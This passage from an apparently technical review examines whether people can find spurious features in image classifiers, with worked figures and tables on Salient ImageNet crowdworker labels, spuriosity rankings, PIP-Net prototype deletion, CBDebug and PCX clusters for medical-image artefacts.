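A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a heatmap has 64 by 64 pixels, and a faulty model makes each pixel brighter by 0.01 on average, while each pixel varies randomly between heatmaps with a standard deviation of 0.1. Someone who looked at one pixel would correctly judge whether the model was faulty about 52% of the time. If the pixels vary independently, the average of all 4,096 has a standard deviation of 0.1/64, or about 0.0016, so the shift of 0.01 is more than six standard deviations. A program that compares this average with a threshold would be right 99.9% of the time. Heatmaps from the faulty model and a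 normal one would look the same to a person. Real differences are surely more complicated, but a network can learn those as well.

The judge also had an advantage that no auditor has, because it was trained on 140 models labelled faulty or clean, and the faulty ones all relied on the same artefact as those in the test. The artefact was therefore closer to disclosed than undisclosed. Training the judge on squares and testing it on stripes would be a harder test. The reply shows that explanations contain the information needed to detect the artefact, but it had no human participants, so it does not contradict the finding that people fail to use that information.

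### What later work makes of the study

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, list Adebayo and colleagues among four studies showing that concept explanations "can actually help people detect AI biases". In that study, only the results from the warned TCAV group clearly support this. Müller and Klausing are also describing explanations that show other images with similar activations, whereas TCAV scores concepts that the user has chosen. The citation is therefore not evidence that reference images help people find an artefact nobody has mentioned. A year earlier, Müller had described the same four studies more cautiously, as assessing whether concepts help. Müller and Klausing's main argument doesn't depend on the stronger wording, since they then say that these studies used features that are easy to isolate, and their own railway experiment uses whole scenes.

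No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between warned and unwarned people. Researchers have worked on the tools instead. A heatmap may not reveal a shortcut in every picture, so *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises heatmaps from many pictures in a table of meaningful image regions. An auditor would not need to pick the right picture and might notice a row for "tag", but a row for "background" would not reveal that the model was responding to blur.

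Most methods for repairing models can be used only after someone has found the fault. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* need labels showing whether each picture contains the artefact, which people can't provide for an artefact they haven't noticed.

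## Crowdworkers label spurious features in ImageNet classifiers

Researchers had planted a bias in most of the classifiers in the experiments so far. ImageNet classifiers also pick up spurious features that nobody planted, and several teams have paid crowdworkers to label them. In the largest project, which Singla and Feizi began, workers made about 25,000 judgements and labelled hundreds of features as spurious. They recognized spurious features they had never heard of before, which most people in the dog-breed study failed to do. Their job was much easier, though, because a program had already isolated each feature and the question specified what would count as spurious.

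### From the network to the questionnaire

The pipeline starts with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. During training, a program slightly alters each picture to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network has to learn the correct label anyway. For each picture, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes was limited to 3. A network trained this way relies little on patterns too faint for people to see, so its units tend to respond to things that people recognise.

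Singla and Feizi then ranked the network's 2,048 final units by their average contribution to each class score and kept the top five for each class. An earlier method looked for units linked to the model's mistakes. That method can miss a network's reliance on water to recognise ducks, because the network makes no mistakes if every duck is shown in water.

For each pair of a class and a unit, workers saw the five images that most activated the unit, out of those the network had assigned to the class. The heatmaps appeared below these images, followed by copies of the images that a program had altered in 25 steps to activate the unit more strongly. A second panel showed the class's name, a definition, Wikipedia links and three ordinary photographs.

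Workers judged whether the red region of the heatmaps focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. The instructions gave examples of each answer, including a tree branch, which is not part of a bird, and water behind an albatross. Workers also rated their confidence and gave a reason. Five workers judged each pair, and Singla and Feizi labelled the feature spurious if at least three chose "separate object" or "background", and core otherwise.

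The researchers first defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the object's label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still a dog. So the researchers asked what belongs to the object instead.

Workers earned ten cents per judgement and about $8 an hour, which implies around 45 seconds for each.

### How reliable the labels are

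Singla and Feizi started with 232 classes, chosen mainly from those with very high or very low accuracy. Workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to the other 768 classes.

| | Pairs | Labelled spurious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 232 classes | 1,160 | 160 | 13.8% |
| Other 768 classes | 3,840 | 468 | 12.2% |
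| Total published | 5,000 | 630 | 12.6% |

The two spurious counts add up to 628, not 630, and the papers do not explain the difference. The 630 spurious features belong to 357 classes, and in 15 of them all five features are spurious.

These counts treat a split vote the same as a unanimous one. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the votes for one feature of the class Alpine ibex, a mountain goat. Two workers chose the main object, two the background and one a separate object, so the feature counts as spurious by three votes to two. One worker who chose the main object thought the heatmaps showed the animal's leg and head, while two whose votes counted as spurious saw a mountain.

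Errors matter more here than in a balanced test, because most features are core. Suppose that one feature in ten is really spurious and that each worker is independently right 80% of the time. A majority of five would then be right 94% of the time, but the workers would label 14.6% of features spurious, and more than a third of those labels would be wrong. If each worker were right 90% of the time, only about 7% of the spurious labels would be wrong. The observed share of 12.6% doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

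The researchers also ran a second study, but it tested whether each feature was consistent across images. For each of the 160 spurious features, they took the class's 65 training images that most activated the unit. Workers saw the five with the highest activation and the five with the lowest, with heatmaps, and said whether both sets focused on the same thing. A majority said yes for 152 features, or 95%.

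Singla and colleagues repeated this check for all 5,000 pairs with a wider set of images, the top 260 for each. The overall pass rate was again 95%, but it was 96.5% for core features and only 86.8% for spurious ones. Perhaps the lower-ranked images contain less of the spurious feature, so the heatmaps highlight something else. It is also unclear whether passing required a simple majority, as Singla and colleagues describe, or agreement by at least four of the five workers, as Wang and colleagues describe. Both report the same 4,763 passes.

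A pass means that the unit's heatmaps consistently highlight the same thing. It doesn't confirm that the thing is spurious, because the second group of workers did not judge that.

### Drakes and water

The labels describe units of the adversarially trained network, but most people use ordinary networks, which are more accurate. To find out whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relies on the same features, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the heatmaps marked:

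$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $m$ is the heatmap scaled from 0 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a pixel where the heatmap is 1 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a pixel where it is 0.5 gets half as much. People can still recognise the pictures easily.

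For the class "drake", a male duck, the ordinary network is right about 95% of the time. Workers labelled three of the class's five features as core, including the bird's head, and two as spurious, including water. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on the 65 images for each feature. "Size" is the total amount of noise, measured in the same way as the limit of 3 above.

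| Unit | Label | Loss at σ = 0.25 | Size | Loss with stronger noise | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1113 | core | 1.5 | 36.6 | 16.9 | 60.4 |
| 1339 | core | 4.6 | 32.9 | 16.9 | 54.7 |
| 736 | core | 0.0 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 55.6 |
| 925 | spurious | 41.5 | 47.5 | 72.3 | 78.3 |
| 341 | spurious | 46.2 | 55.2 | 86.2 | 89.6 |

A loss of 41.5 points means the network got 27 more of the 65 pictures wrong. The spurious regions received more noise in total at $\sigma = 0.25$, probably because water covers more of the picture than a duck's head. But even when the core regions received at least that much noise, the network lost no more than 17 points. The network seems to rely heavily on the surroundings to recognise a drake.

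Singla and Feizi found 34 classes in which noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. They illustrate 15 of these and report similar trends after matching the total amount of noise, but their own figures show that the core feature then mattered more in at least four of the 15. For the coucal, a bird of the cuckoo family, accuracy fell 41.5 points with matched noise on the core feature and 27.7 with matched noise on the spurious one. Matching isn't clearly fairer, since it puts more intense noise on a smaller region, but the result for these classes depends on whether it is done. The drake result holds with or without matching.

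A spurious label also doesn't show how much the feature matters to the classifier. Workers labelled unit 925 spurious for the hippopotamus, the black swan and the American coot as well, and adding noise to the regions it marks lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 27.7, 4.6 and 3.1 points respectively. A team repairing a classifier would need both the label and this measurement.

### Ducks that activate the unit least

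Wang and colleagues object that adding noise makes images unlike those the network will process in use. Networks also differ in how robust they are to noise, regardless of which region it covers. Wang and colleagues instead compare natural images containing a lot of the spurious feature with natural images containing little of it.

To find them, they rank the images of each class by "spuriosity":

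$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

$S(c)$ is the set of units labelled spurious for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on image $x$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the average and standard deviation of that activation within the class. If a class has two spurious units and an image activates them 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations above average, the image's spuriosity is 1. Otter images with high spuriosity show otters in rippling water, and those with low spuriosity show otters on land.

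Ranking images within a class also makes the weakly activating ones more useful than they were in the earlier recognition tests, because the duck images that activate a water unit least show ducks on land. If the top five images show ducks swimming and the bottom five show ducks on grass, a viewer can see that the difference is the water.

The crowdworkers did not have this help because they saw only the top images. Wang and colleagues used the bottom images themselves when they examined Celeb-A, a dataset of celebrity faces. They fitted a new final layer to separate blond from brown hair, and some units responded to faces rather than hair. The top-ranked faces appeared to share one race and the bottom-ranked faces another, which suggests that a classifier might associate brown skin with brown hair. The dataset's best-known bias concerns gender, and the researchers believe they were the first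 to notice the racial one.

This is encouraging, partly because Singla and Feizi had worried that their display would miss signals like race. But the viewers were specialists looking for bias, and they call the consequence for blond people with brown skin likely but did not measure it.

Wang and colleagues measured how spurious features affect accuracy on ImageNet. For each of the 357 classes, they compared accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity and the ten with the lowest. All 89 models they tested did worse on the low-spuriosity images, typically by 10 to 30 points. Models also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This supports using labels from one network to look for faults in another, at least when both were trained on the same images.

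The missing feature explains only part of the gap. A network might fail on an otter on land because the otter is in an unusual pose or behind a fence. The noise test avoids this problem because the rest of the picture stays the same, but it has the problems that Wang and colleagues describe.

The two tests give conflicting results for CLIP when it classifies pictures by comparing them with class names. Singla and colleagues added noise outside the core regions and concluded that the transformer versions of CLIP were highly susceptible to spurious features. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP did better on low-spuriosity images than its accuracy on high-spuriosity images would predict. CLIP may handle noise poorly, or its much larger training set may have included more low-spuriosity images, such as otters on land.

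In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the spurious feature was present. For "car wheel", average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-spuriosity images, many of which show a whole car and could reasonably be labeled "car". Almost two thirds of the spurious features are core for some other class, so workers have to judge a feature separately for each class. Water, for example, is spurious for an otter but core for a lakeshore.

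### Two classes instead of a heatmap

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, showed workers photographs without heatmaps. They first reduced the number of units that each class depends on. They kept an ordinary ResNet-50's units but fitted new weights for its final layer, choosing weights $\beta$ that make the prediction error small while also keeping this penalty small:

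$$\lambda\left(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right)$$

The second term sums the absolute values of the weights. It pushes most of them to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly. Each class then used about 20 to 30 units instead of 2,048, while accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

For each task, Wong and colleagues picked two classes that share an important unit and showed five workers the three images from each class that activate the unit most. The workers said whether the six images shared a pattern, described it in their own words, and judged for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. Votes from more confident workers counted for more.

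The second class helps rule out coincidences. Suppose that water appears in 90% of duck photographs, that the unit does not respond to it, and that the photographs are independent. Six duck photographs would all show water 53% of the time. If water appears in only 20% of the other class's photographs, three photographs from each class would all show water 0.6% of the time. This does not work for ducks and hippopotamuses, which both tend to be in water. Singla and Feizi similarly object that images from different classes can still have several things in common, which is one reason they added heatmaps.

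| | Singla and Feizi | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | five from one class | three from each of two classes |
| Heatmaps | yes | no |
| Workers' task | locate the red region | find, describe and locate the pattern |
| Judges | five crowdworkers | five crowdworkers, with at least three valid answers |
| Test of the labels | noise on the marked region | edited pictures that add the pattern |

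Wong and colleagues come closer to testing reference images alone, because people had to recognise the pattern themselves. Workers identified patterns in 20% more cases for the network with fewer weights than for the ordinary one. But this compares the two networks, and no group saw the same photographs with heatmaps. Five people can all notice the same irrelevant branch, so the workers' agreement doesn't prove that they had found what activated the unit.

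The editing test addresses this by adding the pattern to a picture of something else. Workers had said that a chain-link fence was part of the surroundings of "ballplayer" and water part of the surroundings of "snorkel". When Wong and colleagues edited these patterns into pictures of other classes, the network with fewer weights changed its prediction to "ballplayer" or "snorkel". This is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy under noise, because the spurious feature produces the prediction without the object. The researchers say that they could do this consistently, but they give only a few examples and no success rate.

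### What the workers didn't have to find

In Salient ImageNet, the ranking of units identified which features the model used, so workers didn't have to infer this. The heatmaps largely showed them what each feature was. Workers judged whether the marked region belonged to the object, which is simpler than judging whether the model should use the feature.

Answers to that question cannot reveal spurious features on the object itself, however careful the workers are. If a network recognises a bird species by the red patch that only males have, the heatmaps will mark the patch, workers will correctly say that it is part of the bird, and the feature will count as core.

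The reference images may not have contributed much either. Workers' explanations used the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" 29 times, as expected, since the instructions told them to use the heatmaps and to consult the altered images only when the heatmaps were unclear. Wang and colleagues suggest that a program could do the labelling by outlining the object and checking whether most of the heatmap lies outside it. If that works well, the five photographs mainly serve to show five heatmaps. The study had no group that saw only photographs or only heatmaps, so it can't separate their effects.

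There is also no list of the spurious features that ImageNet networks use, so nobody can calculate what share of them the workers found. The workers saw five of the 2,048 units for each class. In the first 232 classes, they found at least 19 spurious features at each of the five ranks, and more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, so there are probably many more below rank five.

Wong and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the top units leave out. They measured networks' accuracy with only the ten units with the largest weights for each class, and then without those ten.

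| Network and final layer | All units | Top ten only | Without top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary, few weights | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Adversarially trained, all weights | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Adversarially trained, few weights | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

Salient ImageNet used a network like the one in the third row. That network is right only 29% of the time when it uses just its top ten units, and slightly more often when it uses just the others. Singla and Feizi ranked units by contribution rather than weight, so the five they chose may matter more than these figures suggest. Still, a class may have spurious features even if the five features shown for it are all acceptable.

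### Generated pictures instead of photographs

More recent work uses the labels as a benchmark but replaces the photographs with generated images. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that needs the classifier but none of its training data. The program searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures that strongly activate a chosen class or unit. A language model that accepts images then captions 50 of these pictures, and a second copy of the model turns the captions into a report on the classifier's likely biases. Finding the words takes about ten minutes per class, or roughly a week on one machine for all of ImageNet.

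The researchers tested the search on 30 Salient ImageNet classes, 15 with spurious labels and 15 with core ones. In the spurious group, an average of 63 out of 100 generated pictures activated the class, compared with 43 when the prompt was just the class name. In the core group, the averages were 88 and 86, so the search helped mainly where the class depended on something other than the object. Results varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of 31 and 39 in the spurious group.

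Generated pictures can show features that are missing from a dataset, but only if the program can describe them in words and the generator can draw them. A snowy background should be easy, while a particular hospital's tag or a slight blur could be hard. The pictures also show what is enough to activate a class, which may not be what the classifier relies on in real photographs.

Neither study with people measured whether they could detect spurious features. In one, 100 crowdworkers compared generated pictures with Salient ImageNet heatmaps and said whether they were similar in appearance, in meaning or not at all. In the other, participants rated bias reports for classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. Some of the classifiers were trained on data in which one age group was mostly male and the other mostly female. Participants gave the reports an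 average of 4.0 out of 5, but Carnemolla and colleagues had told them about the biases in the data before they read the reports.

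## Prototypes that users can remove, and prototypes that expose unusual predictions

Noticing a spurious feature is mainly useful if someone can correct the model. Part-prototype models seem well suited to this, because they use prototypes directly in their decisions. A person who finds a prototype that shows bamboo instead of birds can delete that prototype, and researchers can measure whether the model improves. In one small study, deleting prototypes helped a little, and using people's judgements to change the training data helped more. Another method groups a model's predictions for a class into typical patterns. Researchers have used it to find artefacts in medical images, though they already knew which artefacts to look for.

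### How prototypes add up to a class score

ProtoPNet computes each class score as a weighted sum of similarities to prototypes, each of which belongs to one class. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, and a later training step adjusts these weights. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced ProtoPNet, reports accuracy within three percentage points of a comparable ordinary network's at recognising 196 models of car.

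Training aims to give every picture at least one patch that closely matches a prototype of its own class, and to keep all patches far from the prototypes of other classes. An artefact that appears in only one class meets both aims. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a blue square on every training photograph of the crested auklet, a seabird. One prototype can match all the squares because they are identical, and photographs of other species don't have them. Heads and wings vary more and often resemble those of other species. ProtoPNet's designers noticed that some prototypes focused on the background and added a step to remove them after training, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025).

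PIP-Net, a later design, treats each channel of its last convolutional layer as a prototype. At every position in the picture, it rescales the channels' responses so that they add up to 1, which pushes each patch towards a single prototype. It then keeps each prototype's highest value anywhere in the picture, $s_k(x)$. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains, the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum:

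$$\ell_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, s_k(x), \qquad w_{c,k} \ge 0$$

Classes can share prototypes, and because no weight is negative, a prototype can never lower a class's score. For example, a photograph of a gull in front of some bamboo might score 0.9 for a "bamboo" prototype, 0.8 for "leaves" and 0.9 for "webbed feet". If "landbird" has weights of 3 for bamboo and 2 for leaves, and "waterbird" has a weight of 1.5 for webbed feet, then landbird scores 4.3, waterbird scores 1.35, and the network calls the gull a landbird.

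Nauta and colleagues describe how ProtoPNet shows the one training patch nearest to a prototype, with a heatmap of the photograph the patch came from. PIP-Net shows the ten training patches that activate the prototype most, so its display looks just like a reference set selected by activation. The user deletes a prototype by setting its weights to zero.

### Six students mark the spurious prototypes

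In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six computer science graduate students to find the spurious prototypes in PIP-Net models for two tasks. In Waterbirds, the network distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. In MetaShift, it distinguishes cats from dogs, and the spurious feature is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The researchers trained three networks for each task, and two students examined each network. For each of the roughly 100 to 200 prototypes PIP-Net learned, students saw the top ten patches and could open three whole pictures.

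The students knew what kind of fault to look for. Their instructions described a classifier that associates wolves with snow and told them to mark prototypes that "do not focus on the correct object". This wording comes close to identifying the background as the artefact, and it resembles the question that Singla and Feizi asked crowdworkers about ImageNet features. As in that study, it would not lead anyone to mark a spurious feature on the animal itself. Some of the students may also have known Waterbirds, since researchers often use it to test for background bias.

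Pairs of students agreed 97.9% of the time on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift. Enouen and Galhotra do not define this measure. If it is the share of prototypes on which both students gave the same answer, 82.4% could be close to chance, because two people who each marked a tenth of the prototypes at random would agree on about 82% of them. The researchers found that MetaShift prototypes separated concepts less cleanly, which would make them harder to judge.

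The students also examined a model whose concepts are words and phrases, such as "hooked beak" or "forest". Agreement was much lower, at 51.4% and 44.8%. The two models had learned different concepts, so the gap doesn't show that patches are easier to judge than words.

The prototypes had no ground-truth labels, so the study has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. It measures accuracy after the correction, including accuracy on the worst group. In Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird type and background. The table also includes two more elaborate corrections: ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and colleagues designed, and CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method.

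| Version of PIP-Net | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 71.9% | 80.9% | 52.4% |
| Marked prototypes deleted | 92.6% | 74.4% | 81.4% | 55.0% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 92.4% | 72.5% | 81.2% | 53.3% |
| ProtoPDebug | 92.5% | 71.6% | 80.9% | 52.4% |
| CBDebug | 93.7% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 57.3% |

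Deleting the marked prototypes raised worst-group accuracy by about 2.5 points on both tasks. Results varied by a similar amount between networks and between sessions, so some of this gain may be due to chance. For the model with verbal concepts, deletion lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 73.9% on MetaShift.

### Why deleting a prototype may not be enough

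If a user deletes "bamboo" from the example above, the gull's landbird score falls from 4.3 to 1.6. This is still higher than its waterbird score of 1.35, because the "leaves" prototype carries much of the same information. Users therefore have to find nearly all the background prototypes. If there are five, and a user has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is 59%. Prototypes that look acceptable may also retain some information about the background, for example if a patch of wing includes a little foliage.

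Deletion also can't add features the network never learned. If the background was enough to recognise most landbirds in training, the network may have learned little about the birds themselves, and deleting "bamboo" and "leaves" would leave it with almost no evidence for a landbird. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is why deletion harmed the verbal model, which had only about 10 to 30 concepts.

Retraining the network on the same pictures can bring the fault back, since the background still predicts the label. Ordinary retraining after deletion reduced PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.4% to 72.5%. The replacements are easy to read in the verbal model. Its five most important concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree" before the correction, and "bamboo" and "green primary color" after deletion and ordinary retraining. "Green primary color" is supposed to describe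 a bird, but it may well be responding to leaves.

ProtoPDebug tries to stop the network from relearning what the user has rejected. It shows the user the training pictures that activate each prototype most. When the user marks a prototype as spurious, the program cuts out the area with 95% of its activation and adds this patch to a set of forbidden patches. Further training then includes a penalty:

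$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y} \max_{p \in P_y,\; f \in F_y} \text{act}(p, f)$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ is the set of prototypes for class $y$, $F_y$ is the set of patches forbidden for that class, and $\text{act}(p, f)$ measures how closely a prototype matches a forbidden patch. Training reduces the penalty by moving prototypes away from the forbidden patches. Users can also mark good prototypes to keep, and the process repeats until they find nothing more to reject. They need to reject the blue square only once to cover every picture that contains it, whereas older methods needed someone to outline the irrelevant area in many separate pictures.

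Bontempelli and colleagues report that ProtoPDebug did better than other correction methods with much less annotation, but it made no difference in Enouen and Galhotra's comparison. This may be because bamboo looks different in every photograph, so a prototype can move away from the forbidden patches and still respond to other bamboo. Enouen and Galhotra also applied ProtoPDebug to PIP-Net, although it was designed for ProtoPNet.

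CBDebug uses the students' marks to change the training data. It records how strongly each picture activates the marked prototypes, then trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of activations and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the picture's weight in retraining is

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

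A waterbird on land is rare in the real data but more common after shuffling, so it gets a high weight. If $\eta$ is 0.875, the picture counts seven times. CBDebug also pastes patches from the marked prototypes into pictures with low weights and keeps those pictures' labels, which makes the background a less reliable clue.

With one student's marks, waterbirds on land had an average weight of 7.1 and waterbirds on water 0.6. These weights raise the effective share of waterbirds shown on land from 5% to nearly 40%. The difference in weights is also good evidence that this student marked the right concepts, because the marked concepts were the method's only source of information about the background. If the student had mostly marked wings and beaks, waterbirds on land probably would not have received twelve times the weight of waterbirds on water.

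CBDebug improved worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 on MetaShift, though its 57.3% on MetaShift is still not much better than guessing between a cat and a dog. It is also unclear how much of the improvement required human judgement. Learning from Failure, a method that uses no human judgements, reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, slightly better than deleting the prototypes that students had marked. For the verbal model, the researchers also used a language model to mark spurious concepts. With those marks, CBDebug reached worst-group accuracy of 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, compared with 51.9% and 89.3% using the students' marks. The results varied too much to show which source of marks was better. The researchers did not try automatic marks for PIP-Net's patches.

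### Convincing matches and mixed prototypes

ProtoPDebug relies on users to identify spurious prototypes, which Bontempelli and colleagues say is easy for sufficiently expert and motivated users. The students' agreement on Waterbirds fits this claim, at least for backgrounds, but a larger study gives some reason for caution. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation, including those from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a similar model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations led people to trust the models' predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and did not help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

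*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. HIVE also grouped the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, so participants did not see the evidence as the model uses it. If they had seen the values, they might have noticed when a prediction relied on weak matches.

HIVE's result does not contradict the students' success, because HIVE's participants had to judge whether a prediction was correct, while the students only had to recognise that ten patches showed bamboo. But a convincing match could mislead a user deciding which prototypes to delete. The catbird prototype, for example, looked green but stood for a dotted texture. A user who sees a plausible patch of bird will probably keep the prototype, whatever property the network is using.

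Mixed prototypes, which combine several concepts, cause a different problem. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people PIP-Net prototypes that a program had selected as the most likely to be mixed. People agreed that 92% of the bird prototypes, 86% of the car prototypes and 71% of the pet prototypes were mixed. The study included no prototypes chosen for being consistent, so it doesn't show how often people would wrongly call those mixed.

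If a prototype responds to both bamboo and wings, a user who can only keep or delete it can't remove one without the other. Michalski and colleagues let users split the prototype. The user sorts its patches into two groups, the program copies the prototype, and further training adapts each copy to one of the groups. Participants rated 80% to 88% of the split prototypes as more consistent than before. When the researchers split bird prototypes automatically, the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. A user could presumably split a prototype and then delete only the bamboo half, but the researchers did not test this.

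### Comparing a prediction with others of its class

A prototype can also be a typical prediction instead of a patch. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method that works on ordinary networks after training. For every training picture of a class, PCX calculates how much each channel contributed to the class score, as in concept relevance propagation. This gives a list of numbers, $\nu$, for each picture.

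PCX then fits a set of bell-shaped clusters to the lists for a class:

$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Each $\mu_i$ is the centre of a cluster and serves as a prototype. $\Sigma_i$ describes how spread out the cluster is, and $\lambda_i$ is the cluster's share of the class. The centre usually doesn't correspond to a real picture, so the display shows the training pictures closest to it, along with reference images for the most relevant channels.

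Suppose that a network recognises flamingos using only two concepts, "red" and "water". Close-ups form one cluster, centred on contributions of 0.6 from red and 0.1 from water. Wading birds form the other, centred on 0.3 and 0.4. The clusters are equally large, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. For a new picture, the contributions are 0.1 from red and 0.7 from water. Subtracting the nearer centre gives

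$$\Delta = (0.1,\, 0.7) - (0.3,\, 0.4) = (-0.2,\, +0.3)$$

so this prediction relies less on red and more on water than is usual for wading birds. It lies 3.6 standard deviations from the centre, and only about one in 665 predictions from that cluster would be as far away. The log-likelihood, $\log p(\nu)$, is −4.4, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary wading bird at (0.35, 0.35). A program could flag the picture automatically if its log-likelihood fell below a chosen threshold.

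The flag means only that the prediction is unusual. The prediction may still be correct, for example if the picture shows a grey flamingo chick standing in a lake. A common fault, however, may not be flagged. If the network recognised a third of its flamingos almost entirely by the water, these pictures would form their own cluster near (0.1, 0.7), and the new prediction would look typical. Someone would have to notice the fault in the pictures shown for that cluster. If the network relied on water equally for every flamingo, there would be no separate cluster to notice.

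Dreyer and colleagues inspected the clusters for ImageNet classes and found many problems, including clusters of cats in cartons or buckets, dogs with tennis balls and lynxes behind fences. One cluster for "tiger cat" showed tigers because the labels were wrong. The researchers also found that blur helped networks recognise milk cans and ties, which is encouraging because heatmaps had failed to reveal blur in the dog-breed study. But they did the inspection themselves, and nobody knows how many faults they missed.

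### Artefacts in medical images

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used PCX with two other displays. One plots pictures by how similarly the network processes them, and the other plots channels by how similarly the network uses them. In both plots, an isolated group may indicate an artefact. The researchers studied skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest radiographs and electrical recordings of the heart. Some artefacts were already in the data, and they inserted others.

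| Artefact | Where it occurred | What PCX showed |
|---|---|---|
| Static noise, inserted | half of the heart recordings for one disease | a cluster with half of the test recordings |
| Timestamp, inserted | 10% of the pictures of a diseased digestive tract | a cluster that clearly used the timestamp |
| Insertion tube, already present | mainly pictures without disease | a cluster whose typical pictures all contained the tube |
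| Extra brightness, inserted | 10% of the radiographs of enlarged hearts | a cluster that seemed to use the brightness |
| Pacemaker, already present | mainly radiographs of enlarged hearts | no clear cluster |

The static noise was so common that the affected recordings did not stand out as outliers, but PCX still gave them their own cluster. The pacemaker case is more like the flamingo example, where every prediction involved water. All the clusters relied on a channel that seemed to respond to devices such as pacemakers, so comparing them did not expose it.

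Pahde and colleagues could not see the added brightness in the reference images for the channels involved, but the plot of whole pictures showed a clear group of brightened radiographs. Perhaps a viewer can recognise a slight change in brightness only by comparing affected pictures with normal ones, which an ordinary reference set doesn't include.

Once someone has recognised an artefact, a program can help find more examples. It trains a probe on the first few labelled pictures to find the artefact's direction $h$ and ranks the other pictures by $h^{\mathsf T}a$, where $a$ is the network's activations. A person checks the highest-ranked pictures and corrects their labels, and the program trains the probe again. With the best layer of one network, a random radiograph with a pacemaker ranked above a random one without 98% of the time. Some highly ranked pictures contained rulers or pacemakers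 that were missing from the datasets' labels.

Researchers can use the same direction to correct the network. One method subtracts the artefact's direction from the activations, but only for pictures that seem to contain the artefact. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on normal test pictures and on test pictures with the artefact added, regardless of class.

| Inserted artefact | Normal pictures | With artefact, before correction | With artefact, after correction |
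|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle, as from a microscope (skin) | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| Timestamp (digestive tract) | 97% | 60% | 92% |
| Brightness (chest) | 81% | 42% | 76% |

Correction left accuracy on normal pictures unchanged to the nearest percentage point. The improvements are large, but they depend on someone having already identified the artefact correctly. Pahde and colleagues knew which artefacts they had inserted and which pictures contained them. They did not measure how often a doctor or engineer without this knowledge would recognise an artefact from the same displays.

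Pahde and colleagues call their process semi-automated. People still have to check the suspicious concepts and pictures and decide which concepts the network should stop using. The researchers warn that an unusual pattern may be valid medical evidence that the network rarely needs, and they recommend that developers and medical experts make these decisions together. In the skin photographs, for example, one cluster for ordinary moles relied on red skin. It takes a dermatologist to judge whether red skin is evidence about a mole, though almost anyone can see that a band-aid is not.

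## Railway scenes: do people object when all reference images share a background?

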